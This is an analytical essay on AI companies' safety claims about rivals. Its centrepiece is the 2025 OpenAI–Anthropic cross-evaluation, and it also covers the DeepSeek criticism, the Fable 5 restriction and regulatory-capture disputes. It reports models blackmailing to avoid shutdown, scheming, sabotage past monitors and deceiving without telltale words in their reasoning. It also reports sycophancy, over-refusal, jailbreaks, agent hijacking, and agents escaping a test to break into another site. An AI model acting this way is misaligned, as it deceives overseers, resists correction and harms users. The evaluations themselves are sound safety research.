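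Bachmann and his colleagues separated three effects. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to other German cars. Others no longer wanted diesels, which hurt any company that sold them. The largest effect was a loss of trust in German cars in general, which reduced the other German brands' sales by more than the switching increased them. Discussion of those brands on social media also became more negative, which supports this explanation. How many cars BMW would have sold without the scandal is uncertain, but its estimated loss was large enough that a modest error wouldn't turn it into a gain.

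No competitor started either scandal. When a warning comes from a competitor, buyers may discount it or think better of the company that gave it, so it could do less damage to the rest of the industry.

### When exposure pays

Suppose a company exposes a flaw and its competitor loses L in sales. A share d of those sales goes to the exposer. The exposer has sales of S and loses a fraction r of them because buyers now trust the whole industry less. Leaving aside the cost of finding the flaw, it comes out ahead if

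d × L > r × S.

If a competitor loses $100 million in sales and 30% of that goes to the firm that exposed the flaw, the exposer gains $30 million in sales. If the exposer sells $1 billion a year, a 3% fall in its own sales cancels the gain. If it sells only $200 million, the fall would have to reach 15%. Fear of a general loss of trust should therefore restrain a market leader much more than a small challenger.

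Firms' restraint in exposing rivals also depends on how buyers group companies. Volkswagen's scandal damaged the reputation of other German cars, so a Japanese carmaker would have had less to fear from exposing Volkswagen than BMW would. Similarly, an American AI lab that criticizes a Chinese model may harm other Chinese models more than its own. But if the lab shows that another American lab's chatbot helps people make weapons, customers may well ask whether its own chatbot does too.

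The restraint disappears when a firm's customers never hear its accusation against a rival, or when the accusation makes the firm's own product look better by comparison. Both are true of brand-name drug makers' petitions against generics. Hardly any patients read these petitions, and those who did would probably feel better about paying for the brand. Petitions also work without changing buyers' opinions, because delaying the generic protects the brand's sales. An AI company is in a similar position when it privately takes a finding about a rival's model to an official who can stop the release.

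Fear of damaging the industry discourages true warnings just as much as false ones. BMW would have lost money by exposing Volkswagen, even though the public would have benefited. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned the road tests that led regulators to Volkswagen. It sold no cars, so it had no such reason to keep quiet.

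## What did OpenAI and Anthropic find when they tested each other?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other was already selling, and both published their results on August 27. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, described the aim as finding blind spots in each company's own testing. A company that exposes a competitor's flaws may also frighten its own customers. Two companies that agree to test each other share that risk, and each has a reason to be fair because the other is about to publish too.

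Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the Claude models can do either. Each company also reported results for its own models for comparison.

Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* pointed out that the testers used programming interfaces for software developers, not consumer products such as ChatGPT. The results are therefore better evidence of how each company trained its models than of what an ordinary user would have encountered.

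### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic mostly looked for misbehavior in simulated situations, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes its methods. Programs based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. An automated investigator also examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. Researchers built other scenarios by hand that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents.

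o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of what Anthropic measured. Anthropic judged o4-mini to be roughly in line with its own models overall, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried Anthropic more. Along with o4-mini, they were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. Often the user had to do little more than ask. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* notes that these results came from tests in which the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it) encouraged the models to comply. A criminal with a developer account could write such a prompt, so the weakness was real. But ChatGPT had OpenAI's own instructions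 and filters, so it may well have refused more often.

Anthropic's models also did badly in some tests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of the truth. In the worst cases, a model at first pushed back against a user's apparent delusions but later endorsed them. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the others to report a simulated employer's crimes to outsiders. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that the Claude models were more prone to what Anthropic called "quasi-spiritual new-age proclamations".

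o3's caution had a cost. It wrongly refused about 4% of requests in a set of extreme cases, the highest rate of any model, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly refused less than 1%.

All the models sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. In June, Anthropic had published a separate experiment on this that covered more companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a comparison in which its own model tied for worst. It also stood to gain, because it had already disclosed Opus 4's blackmail in May and could now show that its competitors' models had the same problem.

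Anthropic also tested whether the models could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded most often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

Anthropic said it was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of these models. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

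### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested whether models follow their system prompt when a user tries to override it. In one test, the prompt contained a secret password, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 never revealed it. In another, a simulated user tried over several messages to get the model to break its instructions. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other models.

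OpenAI then tried to jailbreak the models with 60 questions that its policies forbid them to answer. It tried each question in about 20 variations, making roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from scoring errors. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the others, and scoring errors didn't explain that.

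The most striking difference was in how the models handled questions they might get wrong. Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for hallucination (making up false information). On one set of factual questions, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both refused 33% of the history questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62%. In a separate test about real people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more false information, and GPT-4o did best. OpenAI had turned off web search for these tests. With it on, the factual questions were almost trivial for current models.

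Finally, OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated jobs in which the model could gain something by deceiving people. In one, an agent could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and later had a strong reason to break the promise. OpenAI ran each job 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning turned on schemed more. Overall, the two companies' models hardly differed.

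OpenAI noticed that o3 usually said explicitly in its written reasoning when it was about to lie, but Opus 4 often avoided words like "lie" or "deceive" while doing much the same thing. That would make Opus 4's deception harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

### How an honest test can favor one side

OpenAI explained why these results should not be treated as exact comparisons, in enough detail that, for most of the problems it listed, readers can work out which company's models benefited.

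The source of the attacks can bias the comparison. Suppose 100 attacks work on OpenAI's model and 100 work on Claude, so the models are equally weak, but only 30 attacks work on both. If OpenAI's testers collect the 100 attacks that work on their own model and try them on Claude, OpenAI's model fails all 100 and Claude fails only 30.

OpenAI built several of its tests from material that was chosen or designed to make its own models fail. To test whether users could coax Claude into breaking its instructions, OpenAI replayed, word for word, conversations in which people had defeated particular OpenAI models. It designed almost all the scheming scenarios to provoke its own smaller reasoning models, and it took the factual questions from a set that people had designed to be difficult for ChatGPT. These choices probably made Claude look better than it was, and OpenAI said it had expected Claude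 to do well on the replayed conversations for this reason.

The bias can also favor the tester. If OpenAI trains its next model to resist all 100 of the attacks it knows about, that model will fail none of them and Claude will still fail 30. So the direction of the bias depends on whether the tester has already fixed its own model's weaknesses to the attacks on its list. A company that wanted to embarrass a competitor could develop new attacks against the competitor's model and then run the same attacks on its own.

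Uneven elicitation can also tilt the results in either direction. A badly set up test makes a competitor's model look safer if it measures dangerous capabilities, but worse if it measures how well the model follows instructions. Most of Anthropic's tests used text-based software that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations for its interface, which Anthropic acknowledged may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

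OpenAI left Claude's reasoning turned on in most tests, which would normally help a model. But in one test, the model had to act as a math tutor and avoid giving away the answers however much the student pleaded. Sonnet 4 did extremely well with reasoning turned off, far better than Opus 4 did with reasoning turned on. If OpenAI had published only the results with reasoning on, readers would have underestimated how well Claude could do on this test.

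Message formats also affected scores on the tutoring test. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, which contains separate instructions from the business that builds a product on them. Claude has nothing equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out to keep the comparison direct. When it put them back, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 75% and o3's to above 98%. Testing the models identically therefore made OpenAI's look worse than they would be in a well-designed product.

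Some of Anthropic's tests relied on writing the opening of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's interface doesn't let outside customers do. OpenAI's models may have faced less pressure as a result, which would make them look better.

Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so both companies used AI models to grade them. OpenAI's grader was good at recognizing a flat refusal but sometimes marked a more nuanced one as a failure. For example, if a model ignored an improper request and offered legitimate advice instead, the grader might count that as giving in. The mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, so they made Claude look worse.

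OpenAI's metric for the jailbreak test could make such mistakes more serious. It scored each model only on the 10% of attempts that had produced the most harmful answers, which makes sense because an attacker needs only one method that works. But suppose a model resists all 20 attempts at a question, and the grader wrongly marks two of its answers as completely harmful. The model would average 90% over all 20 attempts but zero over the worst 10%, which is just those two answers.

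Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score its tests, and listed this as a possible source of bias. The bias could have favored Anthropic's models if Claude gave higher scores to answers that sounded like its own, or worked against them if a Claude-based investigator was better at provoking bad behavior in other Claude models.

### Who decides what counts as failure?

The hallucination tests can produce a different winner depending on how they are scored. On the factual questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The main difference was that Claude declined to answer much more often. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets half of them right, while a more cautious model answers 30 and also gets half of those right:

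| How the tester scores the models | Answers 100 | Answers 30 | Better score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Wrong answers (fewer is better) | 50 | 15 | Cautious model |
| Right answers (more is better) | 50 | 15 | Model that answers everything |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 0 | Tie |

A hospital might prefer the cautious model, while a quiz writer might prefer the other one. OpenAI published both refusals and errors, so readers could decide which model suited them.

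In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the simulated user then described a friend having what seemed to be a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave emergency advice. The test counted this as a failure, but OpenAI pointed out that the models were right to break the rule.

Companies also disagree about how a model should behave. Anthropic fellows tested models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two reasonable principles conflict. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and so did models from the same company. A lab that judges a competitor's model by its own rules may therefore report a deliberate decision as a defect. For example, companies might disagree about whether a model that discovers fraud at the company using it should tell the authorities or leave that to people.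 Anthropic's tests measured how often models told the authorities, but a higher rate isn't obviously worse.

The choice of scenario limits what a test can show. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail experiment was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That is a reasonable way to explain a risk that many people find abstract, but a scenario chosen for being memorable is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Readers are also likely to remember the 96% figure and forget how contrived the situation was.

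Test results can also be misleading when a model recognizes that it is being tested. o3 and Opus 4 both sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests. If one model recognizes tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, it will look safer even if the two are equally risky.

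These biases don't all favor the same company. OpenAI's attack lists probably helped Claude, its grader hurt Claude, and its decision to leave out developer messages hurt its own models. Nobody measured most of these biases, so their net effect is unknown. Large gaps, such as GPT-4o's greater willingness to help with misuse, are more likely to be real than small ones, especially since both companies, using different tests, found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. The small differences between o3 and the Claude models are much less reliable.

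A dishonest tester could choose the attacks, settings and scoring rules that hurt its competitor, and give a sensible reason for each choice. OpenAI and Anthropic made such bias easier to detect by describing their methods, and Anthropic also released some of its testing materials.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about a month after the tests ended and before the reports were published. It said GPT-5 was substantially better than the models Anthropic had tested at avoiding sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. The timing left little time to act on Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI didn't claim that the tests had caused the improvement. It said the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities".

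OpenAI's earlier publications support this. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April, OpenAI reported that o3 got 49% of the questions in one factual test right and 51% wrong, so it almost never declined to answer. o4-mini got 79% wrong. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, and it described reducing sycophancy as a major effort already under way.

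OpenAI reported more modest lessons and did not name any flaw it had discovered only because of Anthropic. It said Anthropic's tests confirmed OpenAI's finding that reasoning models tended to be more robust. The tests also covered situations that OpenAI's had not emphasized, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, and gave the company a reason to re-examine some of its evaluations. OpenAI thought that common testing software would make future exchanges easier and that government institutes could help provide it.

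In a statement quoted by heise online, Anthropic said OpenAI's findings had helped it understand the limitations of its own models, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools. So the clearest benefit to the companies was better testing, and there is little evidence that the exchange itself made a particular model safer.

The public may have gained more than the companies. OpenAI's four models were powering ChatGPT at the time, and buyers could now compare them with Claude using results from both developers. According to VentureBeat, the companies hoped the results would help businesses choose the models that best suited them. Businesses had good reason to be wary of GPT-4.1 if they needed strict refusals, and of Claude if they needed a direct answer to every question.

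That information went out of date quickly because both companies have since replaced all the models they tested. By July 2026, Anthropic was publishing simulated tests of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and of models from Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 2025 results are still useful for judging how well cross-lab evaluation works, but not for deciding whose current model is safer.

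Testing by agreement has been harder to repeat. In a later account of its work with outside testers, OpenAI listed independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts, but not exchanges with competitors. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies negotiated another exchange, but it fell through at the contract stage.

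### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025, a few weeks after the joint tests ended and a few weeks before the reports came out. WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* revealed this on August 1. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

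OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety, The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI said everyone in the industry does this. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the access was for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. OpenAI was also disappointed by Anthropic's decision to restrict its access, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic promised OpenAI continued access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

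Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The timing supports them, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access only after the tests were over, and the companies still published together four weeks later. By then, cutting off access would have been too late to suppress OpenAI's findings about Claude.

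It is harder to tell who was right about the terms of service. OpenAI said it was benchmarking, and Anthropic agreed that benchmarking was acceptable, so they must have disagreed about what OpenAI's staff were doing. The same work can serve both benchmarking and product development. If OpenAI gives Claude and an unreleased GPT-5 the same programming task and Claude does better, OpenAI's engineers have a benchmark score, but they also have a target to beat before the launch. Safety tests have the same problem. A lab that studies how Claude handles a conversation about self-harm may use what it learns to improve its own chatbot. The public would probably want it to, but Anthropic could still object that a competitor was using Claude to build a better product.

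## Have AI companies used safety claims against competitors?

A company that warns the public about a competitor's model is unlikely to admit a commercial motive, so outsiders have to judge it by its actions. They can check whether it runs the same tests on its own models and publishes unfavorable results. They can also check whether it gave the competitor notice, whether others can repeat the test, what else was happening when it published, and whether it supports a rule that it already meets.

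Publishing bad results about its own model is probably the best sign that a company is sincere, because doing so hurts the company. But a company could admit that its model flatters users more than a rival's does, which few buyers care about, while also reporting that its model is safer on biological weapons.

Notifying a developer before publishing a flaw matters most when the developer can still fix it. A developer that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so a tester has less reason to wait. A hostile company may be glad to give notice anyway, because the notice could later help someone sue the competitor.

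When others can repeat a test, they can catch false results, but a lab can't responsibly publish its best test questions about biological weapons. Repeating a published test also won't reveal other tests that the company didn't publish.

AI companies release models so often that a safety warning can easily appear close to a competitor's launch by chance. If a lab's competitors launch 30 models a year between them, at random times, any given day has about a 70% chance of falling within a week of a launch. Suppose a company that uses warnings strategically would publish that close to a launch 90% of the time. For a reader who initially thought a warning was equally likely to be strategic or sincere, such timing should raise the probability that it is strategic only from 50% to about 56%.

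A company's request for a rule it already meets is even weaker evidence that it is trying to hinder competitors, because a lab that believes in a precaution will normally take it before recommending it to others. Opposition to a cheaper rule that protected people equally well would be stronger evidence, but companies usually express such opposition in private.

### Comparisons in launch announcements

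When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said it suspected the model was the best-aligned frontier model from any developer, and published comparisons with OpenAI's and Google's models to support this. The timing looks bad because Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro six days earlier, though buyers also want comparisons when a model launches. Anthropic ran the test of misbehavior itself. The results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent, deserve more trust because a security firm, Gray Swan, ran that test.

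Anthropic's launches don't always focus on competitors' safety. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company compared Opus 5.5 with its own recent models in a behavioral audit of about 2,000 scenarios. The rest of the sales pitch was about benchmark scores and a 20% price cut.

Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 were more aggressive. They mocked the idea of a chatbot that slips advertisements into its advice, as OpenAI was preparing to put ads in ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's ads "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who couldn't pay (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about trust and did not involve a repeatable test. Neither the ads nor the launch comparisons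 included a call for new rules, so they were mostly ordinary competition.

### DeepSeek and the American labs

Anthropic's warnings about DeepSeek came with a request that would raise a competitor's costs. The evidence on the other signs is mixed. Clark published Claude's modest refusal figures alongside DeepSeek's. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) describes the test as part of Anthropic's routine evaluations, so Anthropic probably didn't invent it to embarrass DeepSeek. Anthropic kept the questions private, presumably because publishing them could help someone make a bioweapon.

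The timing is suspicious but easy to explain. Amodei spoke within three weeks of R1's release, when many people were asking about it, and Clark was answering a question from Congress. Clark also said that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over China from 18 months to 6. Anthropic would worry about a lead that short whether it cared about safety, sales or both.

Besides tighter chip controls, Clark wanted Congress to help CAISI test all frontier models, "particularly those from foreign developers". Anthropic had let CAISI's predecessor test its models since August 2024, so it would have had little to change. DeepSeek would have had to submit its models to a foreign government that regarded it as an adversary.

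DeepSeek came closest to replying in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The paper rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and said that DeepSeek's external safeguards made its service considerably safer. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) adds that DeepSeek acknowledged "potential risks of misuse" from open release and advised developers to add similar protections. The comparison with GPT-4o is less reassuring than DeepSeek intended, since Anthropic had found GPT-4o easy to misuse too. But it suggests that R1 was less of an outlier than Amodei's "worst" implies.

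*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an independent test published a few days before Amodei's interview, supports the same conclusion. It found that a little extra training could strip the safeguards from R1, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The developers of the last three let customers fine-tune them. So R1 refused less often than its American competitors when people simply asked, but a determined attacker could get around the others' safeguards too.

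OpenAI criticized DeepSeek more harshly and offered less evidence. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. It also said DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explained how to commit identity fraud and other crimes, and linked to a test by the technology company Cisco without giving the numbers. Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on several models. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, but OpenAI's own GPT-4o complied with 86%. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, complying with 26%.

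In the same document, OpenAI proposed security conditions for countries that wanted American AI technology for their data centers. One option was to ban Chinese equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, called this protectionism in "democratic garb" and read it as a request to ban a competitor. OpenAI replied to such criticism that it only wanted conditions on data centers and did not want to stop people from using DeepSeek. The proposed conditions did apply only to data centers, but a ban in the data centers of America's allies would have lost DeepSeek a good deal of business.

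The US government's tests confirmed the weakness but did not show that Beijing had ordered DeepSeek to sabotage anything. Besides the jailbreaks, NIST tested whether attackers could hijack agents built on these models. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. It also reported that an American model did similar work for 35% less, which is useful to buyers but unrelated to safety.

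### Newer Chinese models

Warnings about "Chinese models" as a group became less accurate as the models improved. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help build cyberattacks, but it appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models NIST had tested. NIST noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

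In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills were likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, he linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without naming it. OpenAI sells closed models, so it could benefit from fear of open ones. But Brockman also admitted in the post that OpenAI had underestimated its own models. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Brockman's admission suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to hurt Z.ai.

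Z.ai's conduct also supports the warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The same article argues that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. But Kimi K3's result doesn't refute a warning about GLM-5.3, which is a different model.

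### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led the government to stop foreigners from using the model. This is the clearest case of a finding that hurt an American lab. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon sold Claude to its cloud customers and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

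Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a less accidental course of events, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also called. Some of them may have been competitors with less to lose than Amazon.

Amazon gave notice, but Anthropic had little time to act on it, since Fable 5 was only two days old when Jassy spoke to Bessent. The public could not check the report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. According to Fortune (2026), she found that the technique came down to three words, "Fix this code". She thought the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but her objection is specific enough for other experts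 to check.

It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to restrict the model. He almost certainly knew that the administration and Anthropic were already fighting. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials might therefore have acted without Amazon's report, though perhaps a little later.

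### "Fear-based marketing"

A company can also use a warning about its own model to make competitors look less advanced. Altman accused Anthropic of this in April 2026, after it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands.

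Anthropic said the restriction was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Its first partners included Amazon and Microsoft, which are valuable customers, so the plan was also good for business, though that doesn't contradict the stated reason.

Altman also had an interest in the matter, and OpenAI's policy was similar. If limiting a dangerous model to selected users is a marketing trick, OpenAI was using a version of it too. Since February, OpenAI had run a program that gave trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. According to Ding, it expanded the program shortly after Anthropic's announcement.

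Anthropic talks about danger more than OpenAI does. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), republishing an analysis by the *Financial Times*, found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. We can't tell from this count whether Anthropic is sincere or marketing itself, because a company might talk about risk for either reason.

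Anthropic's warnings served as marketing, but they also hurt the company. Critics argued that the warnings had helped bring about the order against Fable 5. The Decoder partly agrees in *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, but argues that the government mainly wanted control over the technology. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Anthropic's warnings may therefore have raised a competitor's costs, but its own costs came first and were probably higher.

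### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

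Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei rejected the charge in a longer statement, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting small companies from California's new safety law, SB 53.

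Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI bills is hard to defend. In its submission to the White House, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures by mid-March 2025, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier safety. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also came from a part of the industry with money at stake.

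The laws Anthropic supported would also do little to hold back start-ups. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties. It puts lighter duties on smaller companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but a typical start-up could not afford that much computing.

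Companies just above the threshold have the strongest grounds for complaint, because any fixed cost is a larger share of their revenue than of OpenAI's, while a developer with $499 million in revenue avoids it. The costs could grow in Illinois, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

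The rules still apply in full to large competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta are all far above the $500 million threshold, as is Anthropic. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI said it had complied. A lab that had prepared more carefully than the others could gain from rules like these. But the largest developers had already published safety frameworks, so the extra cost to each is probably small compared with its spending on training.

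### Lobbying against the rules

Companies that oppose safety rules have commercial motives too, although people rarely call their lobbying regulatory capture. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect companies that worked voluntarily with it from state laws on frontier model security. OpenAI argued that these laws could help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is a reasonable point about raising costs, but accepting it would also spare OpenAI those costs. In the same submission, OpenAI proposed restrictions on DeepSeek's models.

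Both sides are also well funded. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that planned to spend more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

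### Open weights and the choice of threshold

Accusations of regulatory capture resurfaced in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and officials considered restricting Chinese ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed labs stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. Two days later, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signers at first, and Willison (2026) put the number at 235 by early August. OpenAI signed late, so its alliance with Anthropic was brief. Some signers also had a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power.

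Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei had a serious safety argument for treating models with dangerous capabilities differently, because a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer add safeguards or cut off a criminal's access.

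Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, according to a summary in *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*. The chip controls and the distillation crackdown would mainly burden Chinese competitors, while the safety tests would also apply to Anthropic.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered whether mandatory testing was regulatory capture "dressed as national security". It thought Anthropic was right to propose a capability threshold that exempted smaller developers, but that AI labs shouldn't set the threshold alone.

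The choice of threshold matters a great deal to Anthropic's competitors. A $500 million revenue threshold could exempt a company that gives away a near-frontier model, because the company may earn very little from it. A capability threshold would cover that company, which makes sense for safety because a free model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. But it would also impose testing costs on the companies that hold down Anthropic's prices. A regulator could keep the protection and remove much of the burden by paying for low-revenue developers' tests.

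### The bill that safety advocates called too weak

The AI safety bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress seems poorly suited to burdening its competitors with regulation. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates complained the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

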